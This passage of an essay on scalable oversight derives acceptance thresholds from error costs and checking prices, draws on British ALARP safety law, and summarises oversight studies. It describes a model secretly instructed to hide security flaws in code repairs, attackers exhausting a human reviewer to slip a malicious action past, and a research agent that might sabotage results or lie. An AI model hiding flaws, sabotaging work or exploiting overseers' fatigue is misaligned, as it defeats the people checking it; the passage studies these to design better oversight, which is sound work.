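The remaining option is to measure the judge on easier tasks and extrapolate. Suppose she accepts 2%, 4% and 8% of wrong answers at three increasing levels of difficulty. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts about 11% at the next level, while continued doubling predicts 16%. Three points are too few to tell which is right, and her accuracy could also collapse beyond some level of difficulty. Engels and colleagues argue that skill at a game stays flat until general ability reaches a threshold, then rises, and eventually levels off. For their estimates at a 400-point gap, they assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off.

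Extrapolation also assumes that whatever helped the judge on the easier tasks will still help her on the harder ones. The people in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, for example, may have succeeded partly because of knowledge the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so Recchia and colleagues recommend testing how well a method works as the questions get harder and the models more capable.

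Training against the judge also invalidates the extrapolation, because the errors that remain tend to be ones she misses, even when the questions are no harder than those in the sample.

### When checking is easier than producing

A defender of weak overseers can reply that a judge doesn't need to match the system's ability, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can check a completed grid in a minute or two. Stroebl and colleagues use the term "oracle verifier" for a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, and give the example of a program that checks mathematical proofs. Because its false-acceptance rate is zero, no wrong answer passes even if the system makes a million attempts. The capability gap then does no harm and may even help, since a stronger system finds more proofs.

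Such checks exist only where someone can state exactly what counts as correct. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person has to decide whether the theorem is the one she wanted. FormalJudge similarly depends on a language model to list the requirements. Ordinary software tests are less exact, because a faulty program can pass if its fault affects only inputs that were not tested.

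For many questions, the only good way to check an answer is to work it out again. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers even when it was told to recompute the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2% of them. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own. On the programming problems, the same method made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method works well for a judge that could have produced the answer, so it can't make up for the ability a weaker overseer lacks.

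Checking an answer can also take more work than producing it. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI, describes how verification comes to limit progress when candidates are easy to generate and hard to check. Reducing false positives takes more checking near the frontier of knowledge, and any that get through can make later results worse if the system builds on them. A drug company, for example, might have a model propose a thousand molecules in an afternoon and then need years of trials to find out whether one of them is safe.

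The reviewer's work contains both kinds of question. She can look up a cited case to check that it exists, however capable the system that cited it. But to check whether a court would enforce an unusual clause, she would need much of the legal knowledge required to answer the question herself.

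## Thresholds set by the cost of error and the price of further checking

Suppose the reviewer accepts an answer which says that a court would enforce the unusual clause. Her employer can act on the answer or discard it, and either could be a mistake. Let *L* be what he loses by acting on a false answer and *G* what he loses by discarding a true one, and suppose that the right choice costs him nothing. If the answer is true with probability *p*, acting on it costs him (1 − *p*)*L* on average and discarding it costs him *pG*. Acting is at least as good as discarding when (1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *pG*, which means

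*p* ≥ *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If acting on a false answer is nine times as bad as discarding a true one, so that *L* = 9 and *G* = 1, the threshold is 0.90. It is 0.50 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.99 if the first is 99 times as bad. Only the ratio matters, so neither mistake needs a monetary value.

In terms of odds, the rule is that an answer must be true with odds of at least *L* to *G*, or 9 to 1 here. The reviewer's acceptance raises the odds to 12 to 1 in the first batch and 3 to 1 in the second, so the employer should act only on the answers she accepts in the first batch. If he follows all her marks in that batch, he loses 540 from her 60 wrong acceptances and 80 from her 80 wrong rejections, for a total of 620. He would lose 800 by discarding all 1,000 answers and 1,800 by using them all. In the second batch, he would lose 1,400 by following her marks and only 500 by discarding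 everything.

The threshold is absolute because the formula does not include the judge's resources. The formula also gives a reason to prefer one threshold to another, which the idea of reliability alone could not do.

The probability must be accurate for the answers the employer will actually receive, which may be affected by resubmission or by training against the reviewer.

### Stakes and knowledge

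Some philosophers think that practical needs also determine how much justification knowledge requires. Hannon (2018), in *Why purists should be infallibilists*, argues that fallibilism conflicts with purism, although both views are orthodox and most philosophers assume they are compatible. Fallibilists hold that someone can know a claim with less than conclusive justification, and purists hold that knowledge does not depend on practical factors. On Hannon's account, the best explanation of why inconclusive justification can be enough requires rejecting purism.

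An example from Baron Reed, which Immerman discusses, poses a problem for tying knowledge closely to action. In a quiz, each right answer earns you a jelly bean, each wrong answer brings a very painful electric shock, and you may skip any question. You are asked whether the battle of Hastings was fought in 1066. You distinctly remember learning that it was, and are perhaps 95% sure. If the shock is 50 times as bad as a jelly bean is good, you should answer only if you are at least 98% sure (50/51), so you should skip the question. If knowledge required enough evidence to act on, you would not know when the battle was fought, which Immerman finds unduly sceptical.

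In *Impurism, practical reasoning, and the threshold problem* (2014), Jessica Brown rejects two ways of letting practical decisions set the threshold. The "relevance approach" sets the threshold for a claim according to the decisions for which that claim matters, so a claim that matters to no decision might need hardly any justification. The "unity approach" uses one decision to set the threshold for everything a person knows at the time, so someone with a grave decision to make could lose much unrelated knowledge.

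Hannon bases the threshold for knowledge on the needs of a whole community. On this view, the threshold is ordinarily high enough for people to rely on one another as informants but low enough for knowledge to be common, and unusually high stakes can raise it. *Pragmatic Encroachment and the Threshold Problem* (2023) argues that this view has serious difficulties and offers a different reply to Brown. It also considers claims that bear on several decisions at once, which Brown mentioned only briefly.

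These disputes matter less for acceptance than for knowledge, because people accept an answer for a particular purpose. If one answer affects several decisions, the employer can apply a different threshold to each. Likewise, the person in the quiz can skip the question and still write 1066 in a letter to a friend.

### The price of a further check

So far the employer has had only two options, but he could often also pay someone to check again. The rule that follows is newly derived from the costs, and none of the philosophers discussed above states it.

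Suppose a lawyer can tell for certain whether an answer is true, at a cost of *k* in the same units as *L* and *G*. If the employer pays for this check, he makes no mistake and loses only *k*. He should therefore act on an answer unchecked only if this costs no more, on average, than either checking it or discarding it. The first condition is (1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *k* and the second is the one already derived. Together they require

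*p* ≥ max( *L* / (*L* + *G*), 1 − *k*/*L* ).

He should discard an answer without checking it if *pG* is less than both *k* and (1 − *p*)*L*. With *L* = 9 and *G* = 1, the best choice depends on the price of the check as follows.

| Price of the check (*k*) | Discard unchecked | Pay for the check | Act unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.99 | from 0.99 |
| 0.45 | below 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.95 | from 0.95 |
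| 0.72 | below 0.72 | 0.72 to 0.92 | from 0.92 |
| 0.90 or more | below 0.90 | never worthwhile | from 0.90 |

The threshold for acting without a check is higher when checking takes few resources. It falls as checking takes more, but never below 0.90. At that probability, acting and discarding each have an average loss of 0.90, which is the most a check could save.

Resources thus affect the standard by changing the price of further checking. If a new database cuts the price of a check from 0.45 to 0.045, the employer should raise his threshold from 0.95 to 0.995. If he has no lawyer and no database, he can lower it to 0.90 but no further, even if no one in his position could reach 0.90.

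Alston's rule has a similar form, but he doesn't derive his minimum from anything, whereas here it comes from the cost of error and the price of checking. Above the minimum, his standard depends on what people expect of each process. A standard based on the price of checking works better for the arbitration clause. With a full check available at 0.45, the employer should act on the hurried second look, which is right 95% of the time, but check the reviewer's memory, which is right only 85% of the time. Under Alston's rule, the employer could end up accepting the memory and rejecting the look, because each is judged against what people expect of it.

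Under this rule, an employer may act on one verdict and check a more reliable one without repeating the mistake of preferring the less reliable judge. Suppose one judge's verdict is 92% likely to be right and nobody can check it, while another's is 94% likely to be right and a check costs 0.45. Acting on the first verdict costs the employer 0.72 on average, and acting on the second would cost 0.54. He should act on the first because he can't check it, and check the second because the check costs less than acting on it unchecked. He checks the second verdict only to get something better still, and would act on it as it stood if the check fell through.

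A cheap expert can also make a weak judge almost worthless. In the first batch, 92.3% of the answers the reviewer accepts are correct, as are 36% of those she rejects. If the lawyer charges 0.45 per answer, the employer should have him check the 780 she accepts and discard the other 220. This costs 431, made up of 351 in fees and 80 in lost answers. Sending the whole batch to the lawyer would cost 450, so the reviewer's work saves only 19. If the lawyer charged 0.80, the employer would do better to act on the reviewer's marks without further checks. That would cost 620, compared with 800 for sending the lawyer the whole batch, so her work would save 180.

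### Faulty checks and dangerous rejections

Real lawyers also make mistakes. Suppose a check passes a share *t* of the true answers and a share *f* of the false ones. For the employer to act unchecked, the probability must now reach

((1 − *f*)*L* − *k*) / ((1 − *f*)*L* + (1 − *t*)*G*),

or *L*/(*L* + *G*) if that is higher. If the check costs 0.45, passes 95% of true answers and passes 10% of false ones, he should act unchecked from 0.94 and discard unchecked below 0.73. With a perfect check at the same price, those figures were 0.95 and 0.45. The faults hardly change when he can do without a check, but they remove much of the reason to check doubtful answers, since a pass no longer makes a doubtful answer safe enough to use.

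The reviewer's marking is a check of this kind. Even if she worked for nothing, the employer should follow her marks only when between 75% and 98.4% of the answers in a batch are correct. Below 75%, the answers she accepts are less than 90% likely to be correct, so he should not use them. Above 98.4%, even the answers she rejects are more than 90% likely to be correct, so he should use them anyway. A weak judge can therefore be useful with a middling system but not with a very good or poor one.

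If the lawyer checks only the answers the reviewer has accepted, *f* must be his rate on the false answers she accepted. These may well be harder than average, so his record on other work could overstate how reliable the check is.

The threshold also changes if rejecting a true answer is dangerous. Suppose the AI system reports that the firm must renew a licence by midnight. Renewing needlessly would cost 9, but failing to renew would cost 81 if the report is true. The employer should therefore renew if the report is at least 9/(9 + 81), or 10%, likely to be true.

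This is consistent with a minimum of one half for acceptance, because he can renew as a precaution without accepting the report. The employer should also be willing to pay much more for a check that the lawyer can finish before midnight, because with these costs a perfect one is worth up to 8.1.

### Limits on risk in British safety law

British safety regulation combines a limit on risk with a duty to take further precautions that depends on how burdensome they are. The classic statement of this duty is in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Lord Justice Asquith explained that taking a precaution "so far as it is reasonably practicable" requires the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The law excuses the owner only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

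The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, applies the same test. A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so a measure that costs slightly more than it saves is still compulsory. The legal term for a risk reduced this far is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, this wording lets the regulator set goals for companies instead of prescribing measures.

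The limit came later, from the nuclear industry. HSE first published its document on the tolerability of nuclear risks in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had conducted the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, says that the 1992 version defined three regions of risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the framework beyond nuclear power. As a guide, it sets the limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Above these levels, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. Below about 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable. In between, a company may run the risk only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

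The employer could copy both parts. Suppose he counts a cost as grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the benefit. He must then pay for a perfect check unless *k* is more than 3(1 − *p*)*L*. With *k* = 0.45 and *L* = 9, he may act without the check only if *p* is above 98.3%, compared with 95% when he weighed costs and benefits equally. The multiplier is a sensible precaution if the people an error would harm are not the ones paying for the check.

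His floor of *L*/(*L* + *G*) falls as *G* rises, so a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk of error. The British limit mostly rules this out. A fixed limit is easier to defend to the people at risk, but it will sometimes forbid something that would have done more good than harm.

HSE also distinguishes the cost of a measure from a company's ability to pay for it. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a measure that is required at a new plant may not be required at an existing one, where fitting it can cost far more. But HSE does not consider a company's size or financial position when it judges whether risks are low enough, so a struggling firm must meet the same standard as a rich one if the measure would cost both the same.

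All of this depends on estimating the risk. Companies usually calculate a figure and then compare it with the regions, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, which criticises how people use such targets. Similarly, an employer who sets a threshold for his reviewer can only estimate *p*.

### Holding weak overseers to an error rate

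*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method for enforcing a chosen error rate without estimating in advance how reliable the overseers are. The method makes an AI agent more cautious after each failure. It needs a fallback action that is always harmless, such as doing nothing or passing the decision to a person.

The agent gives each possible action a score for usefulness. Several weaker overseers also score every action, and the method adds up how far their scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The total is the action's penalty. The agent then takes the action with the highest

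usefulness − *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets how cautious it is. Suppose an ambitious repair to a program has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 2, while the fallback has a usefulness of 0.2 and no penalty. The agent chooses the ambitious repair as long as *λ* is below 0.35.

After each decision, the controller gets feedback on whether it caused harm and adjusts *λ*. With a target error rate of 5% and the step size used in the programming experiment, *λ* rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. This means 19 harmless actions offset one harmful one, which keeps the long-run error rate near 1 in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the average error rate can exceed the target by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of decisions. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

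Weak overseers do not lower the required standard here. If they can barely distinguish harmful actions from the fallback, the penalties are small, so *λ* must be larger to have the same effect. Halving the smallest penalty that any harmful action receives doubles the value of *λ* that is certain to be enough. The agent therefore gives up more useful work when oversight is weak.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick repair, a moderate one and a thorough one. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough repair. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the repairs, each seeing only four randomly chosen files from the project. The quick repair was the fallback.

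| Rule for choosing a repair | Repairs with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick repair | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target error rate of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target error rate of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target error rate of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough repair | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The error rates stayed close to their targets, but the overseers' judgement contributed little. Without overseers, one could choose the thorough repair for a random 9% of problems and the quick one for the rest. On average, this would produce flaws in 5% of repairs and solve about 13.5% of the problems, compared with 14.3% for the method. Choosing the thorough repair for 38% of problems would match the 21% flaw rate and solve 18.5%, compared with 19.7%. The controller can meet a target even when the overseers know little, because it can always use the fallback.

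A target rate also needs a reason. Moving from the quick repair to the 5% target adds five flawed repairs and 2.3 solved problems per hundred. If a flaw is nine times as bad as a solved problem is good, the five flaws cancel the value of 45 solved problems, so always choosing the quick repair would be better.

The method has an advantage when conditions change. Overman and Bayati compared it with a majority vote of the overseers, with a pass mark that also adjusted after each result. The two did about equally well in steady conditions. When the chance of a secret instruction jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the vote's error rate rose well above the target, while the new method's stayed within about two percentage points of it.

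In a second experiment, an agent played text adventure games in which some actions were unethical. In one game, it broke the rules at a rate of 21.5% without oversight and 12.7% with a target of 15%, and earned about the same reward in both cases. At the strictest target, 5%, the rate was 6.2%, perhaps because 100 moves were too few for the controller to settle. The researchers counted only violations in excess of the least harmful available choice, so that the agent was not penalised when every option was bad. The measure is therefore partly relative to the agent's options, and a rate of 5% would not mean that the other 95% of its moves were harmless.

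The guarantee depends heavily on feedback. The theorem allows for delays and for random errors that cancel out, but not for a judge who consistently misses the same flaws. If the controller receives reports of only half of the harmful actions, it can hold the reported rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run average. A single failure could do unacceptable harm before the controller learns from it.

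### A reviewer who gets tired

Each check can also become more burdensome as the number of checks grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) considers a program that guards an AI coding agent by either letting an action through or escalating it, which means pausing the agent and asking a person. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to escalating an action, whether it is safe or should be blocked, and a penalty of 50 to letting through an action that should be blocked. If those were the only two kinds of action, the guard should let an action through only when it was at least 98% likely to be safe (1 − 1/50).

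Turan tested guards on 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult. With these costs, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total. This result assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes however many requests she gets, so Turan also simulated a reviewer who tires. Her reliability stays at 100% until she reaches her capacity, then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that got past both the guard and the reviewer.

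| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was worse than escalating about two-thirds of them, because the reviewer wasted her attention on safe ones. Each request to a tired reviewer also makes her more likely to miss later actions that ought to be blocked. If one more request raises that chance by two percentage points for each of ten such actions, it adds an expected loss of 10 (10 × 0.02 × 50, where 50 is the loss from one miss). This raises the total expected loss from the request from 1 to 11, so the guard should let an action through when it is at least 78% confident that the action is safe, instead of 98%, unless refusing the action outright would lead to a smaller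 expected loss. Turan's guard can't refuse actions outright.

An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among many harmless ones. In another simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of harmless actions left the reviewer so tired after 50 of them that she approved the malicious action 40% of the time. When the guard escalated only 26%, the attack did not work until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. After about 250, it worked 80% of the time against either guard.

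Turan acknowledges that the best rate falls below 100% because of the assumed pattern of fatigue, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The figures may also be optimistic, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The labels are also disputable. One person decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous, and three language models playing different kinds of reviewer agreed only moderately. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. People who disagree this much about what counts as dangerous will also disagree about whether a guard meets a given threshold.

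Even the best escalation rate may not be good enough. If it still lets 42% of dangerous actions through, an employer whose fixed limit is lower would have to hire more reviewers or stop the agent from taking such actions at all.

### What a debate-based safety case needs from its judge

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest, and continues the training while the agent is in use.

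The argument depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest during use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The judge matters most for the second claim. If the agent can win by exploiting the judge's mistakes, being good at debate is no evidence of honesty, and further training could make the agent worse.

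How reliable the judge must be depends partly on how many false results the project can tolerate. Suppose the agent produces 1,000 results and the project can tolerate ten false ones. Training then has to bring the error rate down to at most 1%. But if a single false result could do irreparable harm, and the company wants at most a 5% chance of one among the 1,000, the rate can be at most about 0.005%. The judge must be good enough for training to reach the required rate, which is the same for a weak judge as for a strong one.

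The difference also affects how much evidence the company needs. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, it would have to check about 300 randomly chosen results and find no errors. For 0.005%, it would have to check about 60,000. Even a sample that large could mislead the company if the agent lies only about the results that matter most, so the company would also need to arrange its research to prevent any single result from doing that much damage.
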